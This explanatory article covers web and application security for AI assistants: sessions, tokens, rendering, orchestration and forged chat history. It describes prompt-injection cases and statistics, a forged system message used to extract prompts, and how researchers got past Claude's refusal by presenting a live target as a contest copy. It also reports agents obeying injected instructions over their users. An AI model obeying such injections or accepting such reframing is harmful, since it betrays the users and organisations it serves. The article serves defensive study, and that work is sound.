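# Application-layer security of AI assistants: sessions, rendering and orchestration

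## The parts of a deployed AI assistant and the web security rules they rely on

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product that wraps a language model in an interface, stored state and tools. Many companies run their own for customers or staff. Most people reach an assistant through a browser, or through an app that connects to a web server, so it is also a web application: it logs people in, keeps records in databases, fetches data over the network and displays pages. Application-layer security deals with faults in these functions. Engineers have studied most of these faults on ordinary websites for decades. An assistant differs from an ordinary website because its language model reads text written by strangers, and the model's output determines what the rest of the application does next.

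Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe the usual layout of a deployed assistant. A frontend collects the user's words and displays replies. Backend services hold the databases, files, stored memory and outside connections. The model sits between them and turns ordinary language into database queries, web requests or HTML. They conclude that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to an existing vulnerability rather than creating a new one. That vulnerability is in a sink, the component where untrusted text becomes dangerous, such as a database engine, a command line or a page renderer. The sink was already unsafe because it accepted any input it received.

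One request, "summarise my unread email", from a user called Anna, passes through every part where that influence can enter.

### From the browser to the server

Anna types her request into a page that the assistant's server sent to her browser. Any of the pages in her other tabs may be hostile. In the standard example, given in CS 161's textbook chapter *Same-Origin Policy*, a malicious site open alongside Gmail must not be able to read the user's mail or send mail as the user. Browsers prevent this by comparing origins, and a script from one origin may not read data from another. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a page's address, as standardised by Barth (2011) in *The Web Origin Concept*. All three must match. In an example from W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, a page loaded over plain HTTP cannot read a page loaded over HTTPS from the same host, because the scheme and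 port both differ.

The policy sorts pages by where they came from, regardless of who wrote the text on them. An assistant's pages contain a lot of text written by other people. If the browser runs any of that text as code on the assistant's page, the code has all the rights of the assistant's own code.

Anna's request also carries proof that she has logged in. A session is the server's record that a series of requests comes from one logged-in user. The proof is usually a cookie, a value that the server set at login and the browser returns automatically with each later request. Some applications instead use a token, a similar value that the page's own code attaches. The server accepts either one from whoever sends it, so if a thief sends Anna's cookie from another laptop, the server treats the thief as Anna.

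In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a hostile page makes the victim's browser send a request the victim did not intend, and the browser automatically attaches the victim's login cookie. Suppose Anna opens a recipe page that silently submits a form to the assistant's server to add a line to the assistant's stored memory. Because the request carries her cookie, the server saves the line as though she had typed it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed this scenario by analogy with known attacks. The new element is the delay, since the forged line stays in memory and can influence answers and tool use long afterwards.

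The usual defences are a secret value in each genuine form, which a page from another origin cannot read, and cookies that the browser withholds from cross-site requests. A "site" is broader than an "origin". As web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* explains, two subdomains of one domain count as the same site, so withholding cookies does not stop requests from a hostile page on a sibling subdomain.

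### What the orchestrator assembles

The request now reaches the orchestrator, the ordinary code that assembles the model's input, reads its output and runs any tool calls in that output. The orchestrator first loads the conversation so far, using an identifier that the browser sends. If it doesn't check that the user is allowed to see that conversation, it has a broken object-level access control flaw, which engineers usually call insecure direct object reference (IDOR). If Anna requests conversation 5002 instead of her own, 5001, the server returns another customer's conversation. The flaw is in the orchestrator's code, so a better model would not fix it.

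The orchestrator then combines the developer's instructions, the stored conversation, Anna's sentence and a list of tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call, a structured request for the orchestrator to run a function, in this case one that fetches unread messages. The orchestrator, not the model, opens the mailbox through a connector, a link to Anna's mail account that uses a stored token. The mail provider accepts the token because Anna once granted it, but cannot tell whether a particular request reflects her wishes or someone else's.

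The messages then come back across a trust boundary that is easy to miss. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that should not fully trust each other. The connection to the mail provider is encrypted and authenticated, but the authentication confirms only the provider's identity. Anyone who knows Anna's address could have written the messages. The orchestrator appends them to the model's input and calls the model again.

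The assistant can then become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a stranger who cannot open Anna's mailbox emails her a request for last month's messages, and the assistant, which can open the mailbox, forwards them. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses nearly the same example. It adds that the attacker need not choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes puts every assistant that summarises it at risk.

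Server-side request forgery (SSRF) exploits the same confusion to gain a server's network access. The attacker makes the server fetch an address the attacker chose. For example, an email to Anna contains a link to a machine inside the assistant company's private network. The page-reading tool runs on a server in that network, so when it follows the link, it retrieves a page that no outsider could have opened.

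Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, traces a similar flow for an assistant that must summarise quarterly sales and email the report to the leadership team. Each tool runs with credentials delegated from the user. Errico concludes that no component that processes untrusted text can serve as a reliable security boundary, and includes the model, its prompt templates, its memory and the control logic around them among these components. On this view, the check belongs at the last point before a tool acts.

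### The reply on the screen

The model writes its summary, and the server streams it to Anna's browser a few words at a time. Code in the page turns the text into HTML with headings, links and sometimes images. That code treats the text as the assistant's own because it came from the assistant's server, but anyone whose email went into the summary may have influenced it.

The classic result is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs in a victim's browser with a trusted site's identity. Suppose an email induces the model to include a script in its summary. If the page inserts the reply as live HTML, the script can read Anna's other conversations. The same-origin policy does not stop this, because the script now belongs to the assistant's origin. The page must encode or sanitize the model's output before displaying it, which is the long-established fix for comments from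 anonymous visitors.

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a second layer that limits the harm if cleaning fails. The website uses it to tell the browser where it may load scripts, images, fonts and other resources from. If the policy allows images only from the assistant's own host, the browser does not contact an attacker's server to load an image in a reply. Without that restriction, the image's address could contain private text, which the browser would send to the attacker when requesting the image. Researchers demonstrated this route with EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

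Some replies have to run code to be useful. Designers run that code in a sandboxed frame, an embedded page whose powers the browser restricts. For example, Anna asks for a chart of who writes to her most, and the model produces a small interactive page. In a suitably restricted frame, the page's script can draw the chart but cannot read her cookies or the conversation around it.

### Instructions and data in one channel

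These rules all separate one party's material from another's by origin, owner or permission, but the model's input has no such separation. Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model follows as an instruction. It is called indirect when the text arrives inside a document, email or web page.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains the cause of prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection. In SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a form, and poorly written code inserts it into a real command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. A language model does not receive instructions and data separately. It predicts the next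 token, or fragment of text, from all the text before it, including the developer's instructions, Anna's request and a stranger's email. Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, mark the data with special tags, or scan for suspicious passages. David C objects that each of these methods imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction.

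Sources disagree on how closely prompt injection resembles classical injection flaws. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 105 studies, treats it as a modern form of them, and the standard catalogue of software weaknesses now lists it as CWE-1427, among the improper-neutralisation faults. David C calls the analogy dangerous. Both views are partly right. The cause is the same, since in each case a system takes data for instructions, but the analogy can mislead developers into expecting a fix like the parameterised query, and nobody has found one.

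Real attacks no longer look much like commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads as a routine follow-up on restructuring paperwork, and mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would find little in this email, and OpenAI compares spotting such messages to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

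### A model that resists and an application that refuses

Developers can therefore make the model less likely to obey an attacker, and they can also make the application safe when the model does obey.

Training has done a great deal to protect agents from prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains the agent in its Atlas browser to resist these attacks. OpenAI trained a second model to invent attacks, let it test each one on a simulation of the agent, and then trained the agent to resist those that worked. In one successful attack, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI found that attack itself and shipped a newly trained model in response, but it concedes that prompt injection is unlikely ever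 to be fully solved.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, mostly of the 2025 generation, and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To count, an attack generally had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to provoke, so the paper treats the rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability rather than a forecast of attacks in the field.

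Later models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is strong evidence that training and safeguards work in combination. But even if the scenarios were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true attack success rate as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, and attackers do not choose at random. On a benchmark built by the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% of the time within fifteen attempts.

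Those fifteen attempts come from a fixed set of known attacks. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios. In coding tasks, 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, with at least one success in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Probes that inspect incoming tool results cut the success rate to 12.80% of attempts, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 scenarios. Anthropic thinks this attacker has a large advantage over a real one because it had 200 tries per scenario and access to the scenarios beforehand.

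The results of that test are hard to attribute to a model alone, because a user's exposure depended partly on a routing rule outside the model. Anthropic's service sends requests that trigger certain safety classifiers to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It sent about 64% of the requests in this test to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the two models' results are not directly comparable, because the classifiers chose which requests went to each.

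The risk also depends on how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks typed into the chat and 3.77% of attacks hidden in content it processed. In Anna's case, the attacker hides the attack in content. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark that attacks succeeded on the newest leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

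Application controls instead limit the model's privileges. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, the orchestrator handling Anna's request would refuse every call to the email-sending tool once a stranger's message had entered the model's input. Even if the model then followed instructions in the message, it could not send anything with that tool. The rule prevents what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. It also means Anna can no longer ask the assistant to read her mail and answer the urgent messages in one go.

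OpenAI is less strict in ChatGPT. Its engineers look for connections between a source, through which an attacker can influence the system, and a sink, which here is an action such as following a link or sending data to a third party. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because training leads the model to refuse. For the rest, a mechanism called Safe Url is designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the information to the user for approval or blocks the transfer. Approval can also fail. Errico points to research in which attackers forged the approval dialogue, and to reviewers who approve requests without checking them properly when an assistant performs hundreds of actions a minute.

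Some controls outside the model can still misjudge. Anthropic's coding product pairs the probes on incoming data with a classifier that blocks outgoing tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. Either check can be wrong, but an attacker cannot persuade the orchestrator to use a permission it does not have. Errico's proposal combines fixed rules with case-by-case judgment. It always forbids some actions, such as deleting a production database, and judges others by what the assistant has already read and what the user asked for. This context matters because reading customer records and sending an email may each be permitted, while doing one straight after the other is a leak. However, judging a user's intention brings back some of the uncertainty that a fixed rule avoids.

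A fixed rule is still the better protection for mail leaving Anna's account, because it does not depend on how often the model follows malicious instructions. But it cannot protect everything she asked for. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks the assistant to check for urgent email, and a fake marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A connector with read-only access would prevent the assistant from marking the email as read. Omitting it from the summary requires no tool call, so Anna has to depend on the model to ignore that instruction.

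## Login sessions, access tokens and connected accounts

Every rule about who may use Anna's mail connector depends on the server correctly identifying which requests come from Anna. After login, the server identifies her only by her session, so an attacker who takes over the session can type requests as Anna without needing prompt injection.

A stolen assistant session exposes the chats and files its owner has saved over months or years, compared with an address and some past orders for a stolen session on a shop's website. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced a stricter login option. One reason it gives is that a ChatGPT account can accumulate sensitive personal and professional material and can connect to many of a person's other tools.

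Those connected tools may be more useful to the thief than the chats. The connectors' tokens stay on the assistant's servers, but the thief can use them without seeing them, by asking the assistant to search the mailbox for passwords. Anna's mail password and second login factor don't protect her mailbox, since the thief never logs in to the mail provider. If the account includes a coding assistant such as OpenAI's Codex, the thief may be able to change a company's software as well as read it.

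### From login to logout

A session begins when Anna proves who she is. She may use a password, a passkey (a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine site) or single sign-on, in which one service confirms her identity to another. The server then sends her browser a session cookie containing a long random identifier.

In a session fixation attack, the attacker visits the site, gets a valid session identifier that nobody has logged in with yet, and plants it in Anna's browser, for instance from a hostile page on a sibling subdomain, which can set cookies for the whole domain. Anna then logs in. If the server keeps the old identifier and marks it as logged in, the attacker can use it to act as Anna. Issuing a new identifier at every login prevents this. Servers that offer tools to assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open connection standard, also have session identifiers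 to protect.

A hostile page can also log Anna's browser into the attacker's account. If she doesn't notice, the contract she pastes into the chat goes into a history that the attacker can read.

The browser has to store proof of login between requests. If it is in a cookie marked HttpOnly, an injected script cannot read it, but can still send requests as the user while the page is open. A script can read a token kept in the page's own storage and send it to the attacker for later use. In one demonstration, researchers took over an account through a shared link.

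Assistants that run outside the browser keep their tokens on the user's computer, where other programs may be able to read them. In June 2026, the security news site The Hacker News reported a theft of this kind. A package named codexui-android, which had more than 29,000 downloads a week, provided a working remote web interface for Codex. According to Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, for about a month it also sent the user's Codex login tokens to an attacker's server every time it ran. The malicious code was in the package on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, but not in the source code on GitHub, so developers who read that source before installing the package would not have found it.

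Renewal matters most for connectors. Most of them use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives an access token, which it sends with each request, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Access tokens often expire within hours. If an access token lasts one hour and a refresh token ninety days, a thief who copies only the access token has at most an hour of access, while one who copies the refresh token may have three months. Some servers therefore make each refresh token work only once and issue a replacement at every exchange. If someone presents a used token again, two parties must hold copies, so the server cancels the whole series. The thief can still use the account until that happens.

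Logging out often fails to end all of this access. Deleting the cookie from Anna's browser has no effect on a copy elsewhere, so the server must also cancel its own record of the session. Some servers keep no record and instead issue signed tokens that state the user and the expiry time. These are quick to check but hard to cancel early, because the server has to keep a list of cancelled tokens and check it on every request. The mail connector is authorized separately, so Anna can log out of the assistant, or stop using it altogether, and leave behind a token that still opens her mailbox.

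Tokens are limited by scope and audience as well as by time. A token's scope determines what its holder may do, such as read mail but not send it. Its audience is the service that should accept it. A login token issued for one website should be useless at another, even when both use the same single sign-on. If the websites don't enforce this limit, an attacker who compromises the least protected one can get into all the others.

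### A forum login that opened an internal repository

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron started from OpenAI's public help forum and reached its internal code in under 72 hours. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini published their account, *Hacking OpenAI*, in September as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026). The researchers stopped their attack once they had proved their access, but the forum, the accounts and the repository were all real and in use.

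The forum runs on Discourse, a widely used forum program, and lets people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. The team suspected that whoever controlled the forum could reach other OpenAI services through that login. Discourse was a hard target, so they looked at the software it depends on. Discourse normally checks uploaded images with a tool that cannot read HEIF, the default format for iPhone photos. It passed HEIF files to ImageMagick, which decoded them with the libheif library. A file uploaded by a stranger therefore reached complicated, old-fashioned code almost directly.

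On 23 July the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of Discourse's server software and asked it to inspect the installed libheif package. The model found that the package lacked some security fixes, including one for a heap buffer overflow, a fault in which a crafted image makes a program write outside the memory reserved for it. An attacker can use such a fault to run code on the server. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) notes that nobody had treated the change as a security patch. According to *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026), the flaw received a public entry in May 2026, but Debian, the Linux distribution under Discourse, did not patch its package until 8 August. Discourse's list of dependencies did not include the library, so a scan of that list would have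 missed it.

The flaw was harder to exploit than to find. Opus 4.8 wrote an exploit that worked only with memory address randomization, a standard protection, switched off, and several more sessions failed to get past that protection. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and within three hours the new model had a working exploit on a local Mac. It then adapted the exploit to the kind of server Discourse uses. Cornelißen reports that Claude at first refused to attack someone else's live system, so the team directed it at their own hosted copy of Discourse, disguised as the target in a hacking contest. Early on 25 July, the researchers had administrator access to OpenAI's forum.

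Another flaw, in OpenAI's login system, made it possible to go from control of the compromised forum, which Discourse hosted for OpenAI, to access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in there, including OpenAI's staff. Those people did not have to click on anything. OpenAI has not publicly described the flaw. The main products may have failed to check the intended audience of a proof of login and accepted one meant for the forum, or the forum may have had permission to request logins it never needed. Either way, Discourse was only an example, as Trent stresses, and an attacker could have got the same result through any other service that used the same login.

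Researcher rootxharsh and colleagues say they compromised several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, though *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) mentions only one. One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's organisation on GitHub, the code-hosting service. The researchers told that employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request, a proposed change to the code, in OpenAI's main internal repository. This proved that they could reach the repository, so they did not need to read anything secret. They needed neither a GitHub password nor a flaw in GitHub, because the employee had already given Codex access.

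The team had submitted its first report to OpenAI between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on 25 July. It added the employee account and the pull request that afternoon and stopped testing at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had a fix and a sandbox for image processing ready on 27 July and published an advisory the next day.

OpenAI paid a bounty of $6,500 on 1 September and said that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". Its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the hosted forum. The exclusion is reasonable because OpenAI cannot easily license strangers to attack another company's servers. But it also left honest researchers without permission to test a machine that criminals could attack anyway, and whose compromise could expose employees' accounts. Trent thinks the payment was far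 too low for a route into the company's code.

The case is evidence about both AI exploit writing and login system design, which press coverage has tended to conflate. Claude found an unpatched library and wrote the code to exploit it, and the change from failure to success within a day of a new model's release is striking. People chose OpenAI as the target, saw that the forum login might matter and found the flaw in it. Hacktron itself says that skilled human guidance remained important. Better exploit writing makes it more likely that some forum will be compromised, but the login system determines how much else is compromised as a result.

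Hacktron went on to test the flawed image library at other companies, and Trent puts the cost of the whole campaign at under $3,000 in model usage. The models usually needed a day or two to adapt the exploit to a new target, even when the exact library version was unknown. The researchers uploaded thousands of malformed images and repeatedly crashed image-processing programs, but as far as they know, only Shopify noticed.

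### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

A year earlier, criminals had exploited connected accounts on a large scale. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to those companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of how an attacker used stolen Drift tokens from at least 8 to 18 August 2025.

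The attacker first counted the records in each company's account, then exported them in bulk, including user details and support cases. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service. Google's analysts believe the main purpose of the theft was to obtain these credentials. A support case can easily contain a password that a customer pasted in to get help, so one stolen token could expose further credentials. The attacker deleted the query jobs to hide the activity, but the logs survived.

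Salesforce answered the attacker's requests because they carried valid tokens. The attack did not involve a flaw in Salesforce's core platform or require tricking a language model. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift. Eight days later Google reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

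Google's written account gives no number of victims, but Austin Larsen, a Google analyst, told CyberScoop that the company knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". The Hacker News (2025) reports the same figure. An organisation could have had a token at risk without losing data, but a single supplier had still held working tokens that gave access to the records of hundreds of other companies.

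### Assistants that act inside the browser

A connector limits an assistant to the accounts its user has chosen to connect, but an assistant that acts inside the user's browser can use every site where the user is logged in. If Anna asks a browser agent to find a cheaper phone contract, the agent can also open her bank, her employer's payroll page and her health insurer, and her browser will attach the right cookie each time. The sites cannot easily distinguish the agent's clicks from hers. The agent can also read a page on one site and type what it found into another, which the same-origin policy prevents ordinary scripts from doing.

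Malicious browser extensions, as well as hostile text on a page, can put AI assistants at risk. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that researchers at Forever Security had used a single extension to hijack the assistants in five products built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome. These were demonstrations, and the report describes no attacks in the wild. The attack works only if the victim already has the attacker's extension running.

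All five products have the same basic design. A component in the browser can do things such as look at the screen, open files or click, and it takes commands from the company's servers through one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome. Extensions cannot normally command the component, but many of them may change web pages, as ad blockers do. The researchers' extension combined that permission with another common one, for altering network traffic, to insert its own code into the trusted page. The component then carried out the code's commands as though they had come from the vendor, because the browser checked which page had sent them and the altered page still had the correct address.

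| Product | Control of the AI agent | Local files | Other access shown | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | Camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | CVE-2026-0628, fixed January 2026 |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | Screenshots, browsing history, browser profile | No CVE |
| Microsoft Edge | Yes | No | None listed | CVE-2026-55945, fixed 2 July 2026 |
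| Opera Neon | Yes | No | None listed | No CVE |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | None listed | No CVE |

The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws) and rest on Forever Security's own account, although the company says it received bounties for all five, from $600 for Claude in Chrome to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet. The text of The Hacker News's article mentions a single click by the victim once the extension is running, but its table lists no clicks for any of the products.

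How serious this is depends on what the extension could already do. An extension allowed to change every page can already read Anna's webmail and click its buttons, so controlling an agent adds convenience and perhaps some reach. Reading files from her disk or switching on her camera is a much larger step, because extensions are not supposed to control the browser itself. The published severity scores, 8.8 out of 10 for the Chrome flaw and 4.2 for the Edge flaw, fit this reading.

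### Narrower access and its costs

The fix for over-broad single sign-on can be almost invisible to users. Anna can keep using one account for the forum and the product if the login server issues a separate proof for each and each service rejects proofs meant for the other. Trent wants community and product identities to be entirely separate, so that a forum login never leads to ChatGPT, Codex or GitHub. This is safer because it still works if someone misconfigures the login server. But it gives every user a second account to manage, and if the forum's own passwords are weak, it brings back problems that single sign-on had solved. For employees, whose accounts reach internal code, the added safety seems worth the extra account.

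Stronger login might not have stopped Hacktron. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, which anyone has been able to turn on since April 2026, replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys and switches off account recovery by email and text message. It also shortens sessions, alerts users to each login and lets them review active sessions. These measures work well against phishing and against a thief with a copied cookie. Hacktron, however, began with users who had already logged in correctly, and shortening sessions achieves little if a flaw lets an attacker create new ones at will. OpenAI's support staff also cannot help users who lose all their keys, which many people would find hard to accept. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required Advanced Account Security for individual users of its most permissive cybersecurity models, though organisations may instead show that their single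 sign-on resists phishing.

Short-lived tokens have a similar limit. Google's advice after the Drift theft included setting session timeouts in Salesforce, which reduces the value of a stolen session. But the attacker also had refresh tokens, which are designed to outlast a timeout. Tying the tokens to their proper holder would have been more effective. A service can require the application to prove with every request that it also has a secret key, or can accept the token only from the application's known servers. Most of the addresses that Larsen and colleagues list for the attacker belong to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, so restricting the token to known servers would have blocked them. These measures require the supplier to manage keys or to tell each customer whenever its servers move. Very short grants are also a particular problem for assistants, because a report that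 Anna has scheduled for six in the morning will fail if its permission expired overnight.

Narrow scope limits the damage a thief can do with a valid token. An assistant that summarises Anna's email needs permission only to read her messages. A thief who stole its read-only token could read her mail but could not write to her colleagues in her name. Similarly, a chat agent that records sales enquiries should not need permission to export every support case. Narrow scope is harder to apply to general assistants, because people buy them for tasks they haven't thought of yet. A supplier that asks for few permissions at the start must interrupt users later to ask for more, so many suppliers prefer to ask for everything at the start.

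Interrupting the user to ask for a passkey is worthwhile for a few actions. In July 2026 The Hacker News described AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents that Zenity Labs had found and OpenAI had fixed by 8 June. An employee who clicked on one phishing link could unknowingly create an AI agent that the attacker controlled, with the employee's access and with approval requests switched off. The attack used cross-site request forgery (CSRF), so it used the employee's session without stealing it. If the server had required a passkey before creating the agent, the forged request alone could not have completed that step. The same check makes sense before someone connects a new account or turns off approvals. Requiring it before every message the assistant sends would prevent the assistant from finishing jobs unattended.

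The simplest way to limit a browser agent is to run it logged out, in a separate profile without the user's cookies. Anna's agent can still compare phone contracts this way, and a hostile page that takes control of it can't reach her bank account or mailbox. But the agent can't check what she pays now or move her to the new contract, so she has to do that herself or log in to that one site so the agent can. A logged-out profile also doesn't protect the files on her computer. In Forever Security's tests on Chrome and Comet, the extension could read such files even when the user wasn't logged in to the sites they concerned. An employer can guard against that kind of attack by allowing only approved extensions, but its staff would lose others they had found useful.

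## Conversation history and stored memory

A language model keeps nothing between requests. When Anna follows up with "and what about Friday's messages?", the model can interpret the question only because the orchestrator resends the earlier conversation with it. Anyone who can change the stored conversation between replies can therefore change what the model treats as having already happened.

Each message in the conversation has a role. Model providers generally use four: system for the developer's instructions, user for what the person types, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for what tools return. Providers train their models to give the most authority to system messages and less to user and tool messages. This scheme, called the instruction hierarchy, works only if the application labels each message correctly.

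### Three places to keep a conversation

If the website keeps the conversation on its own server, the browser sends only the new message and an identifier, and the orchestrator looks up the earlier turns. Visitors cannot rewrite those turns, but the site has to protect a database of everything they have typed and check that each identifier belongs to the person using it.

The site can also store the conversation with the model provider, for example through the Threads feature OpenAI offered in 2025. Visitors still cannot edit the record, and the site has less to store. But the provider's retention rules apply to the record, and the site must still track which conversation belongs to which visitor.

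The cheapest option is to keep the conversation in the visitor's browser, which sends all of it back with every request. The site needs no database and keeps no transcripts. However, visitors can edit a request before sending it, so they can change what the assistant said earlier or add messages that were never part of the conversation. Online shops once made the same mistake by storing an item's price in the web page and charging whatever price the browser sent back.

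*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) found all three arrangements among 17 plugins that small organisations use to add a chatbot to their websites. Eight plugins relied on the browser. One plugin had the browser contact OpenAI directly, which gave every visitor the site owner's secret API key. Its developer had only partly fixed the problem by the time the paper appeared.

### Forged turns in website chatbots

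The researchers searched an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found the 17 plugins on 10,417 websites. They then installed each plugin on a test site and inspected its traffic. Eight plugins, used on about 8,000 of the sites, took the conversation history from the browser, and none of them checked it. Seven accepted forged system and assistant messages, and the eighth accepted only forged assistant messages. The plugins' dashboards gave website owners no sign of the forgery.

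The 8,000 count is an upper estimate of the working chatbots at risk, because only 125 of the 200 sites checked by hand had a chatbot that answered. The study left out larger commercial services such as Zendesk and Intercom.

To test the effect of forged messages, the researchers tried to extract the system prompt (the developer's instructions) from chatbots on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt worked on 1% of the sites. Adding a forged system message raised the success rate to 56%, and adding a forged assistant message instead raised it to 55%. The researchers did not have the real prompts for comparison, so they counted a reply as a leak if at least three of its sentences read like instructions to a chatbot. About three quarters of the extracted prompts were slight variations on public templates, so the leaks often revealed little. But the attacks still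 showed that visitors could use forged messages to get past a refusal that the models were trained to give.

The team also built a simulated shop selling water bottles and ran 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in it, ten times in each configuration. In one attack, a visitor tried to make the shop's chatbot write a Python program, which would give the visitor free use of a model the shop pays for. Only the five OpenAI models accepted extra system messages mid-conversation. The table shows how often they wrote the program.

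| Shop's own instructions | Forged system message | Same text as an ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|
| No firm limits | 49 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Told to refuse unrelated tasks | 31 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Told specifically not to write code | 12 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Across the whole study, Kaya and colleagues report that injected instructions triggered unauthorised tasks in 25 to 100% of cases when a plugin broke the separation between roles, and in 0 to 25% when it kept them apart. They report that forged histories increased success three- to eightfold overall. The counts are more informative than this multiple, which cannot be calculated where the ordinary message never worked. The researchers attribute the size of the effect to instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches models to refuse when a user message tries to override a system message. Relabelling the same text from "user" to "system"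 therefore puts it outside the cases the training covered.

Protecting the history would not have stopped every attack. In another test, the visitor tried to make the chatbot post a suspicious link in a Slack channel that the whole company could read. The three Gemini models posted it every time, even when the instruction came in an ordinary user message. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the attacks were simple and written for the study, so the rates are weak evidence about current models or skilled attackers. The comparison between roles is more likely to hold, because the models and attack goals were the same for both.

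Fifteen of the plugins also broke the separation because they could copy text from the website, including customer reviews, into the chatbot's knowledge base. Among 100 online shops, 13 had chatbots that repeated details from such reviews. Seven plugins inserted the copied text as system messages, which could give a stranger's review the developer's authority without any forged request. In the simulated shop, attacks hidden in reviews succeeded least often when the text had the tool role, and up to five times as often in other positions. Even with the tool role and strict instructions, they worked about 5 to 10% of the time.

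These faults matter more as the chatbots gain tools. By April 2025, 144 chatbots using the most popular plugin had at least one tool, and 42 had tools that the site's own developers had written for tasks such as looking up orders. A shop's chatbot might, for example, ask for a postcode before it reveals an order. If the only record of that check is in the conversation history, a visitor can forge an earlier assistant message confirming that the postcode matched.

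The researchers told the eight plugins' developers about history forging in October 2024. The developer of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half the affected sites, moved the history to the server by December. The second most popular plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts the message. Its developer explained that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". The other six had not fixed the fault when the paper appeared in November 2025. The seven unrepaired plugins were running on about 5,700 sites in April 2025. The paper identifies plugins only by number, so site owners cannot look up the plugin they use.

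### Signing the history

A site that wants to leave the history in the browser can sign it. The server computes a keyed hash of each message, a short code that depends on both the message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code for an altered message. HMAC is the standard way to compute one:

tag = HMAC(key, session, turn number, role, text)

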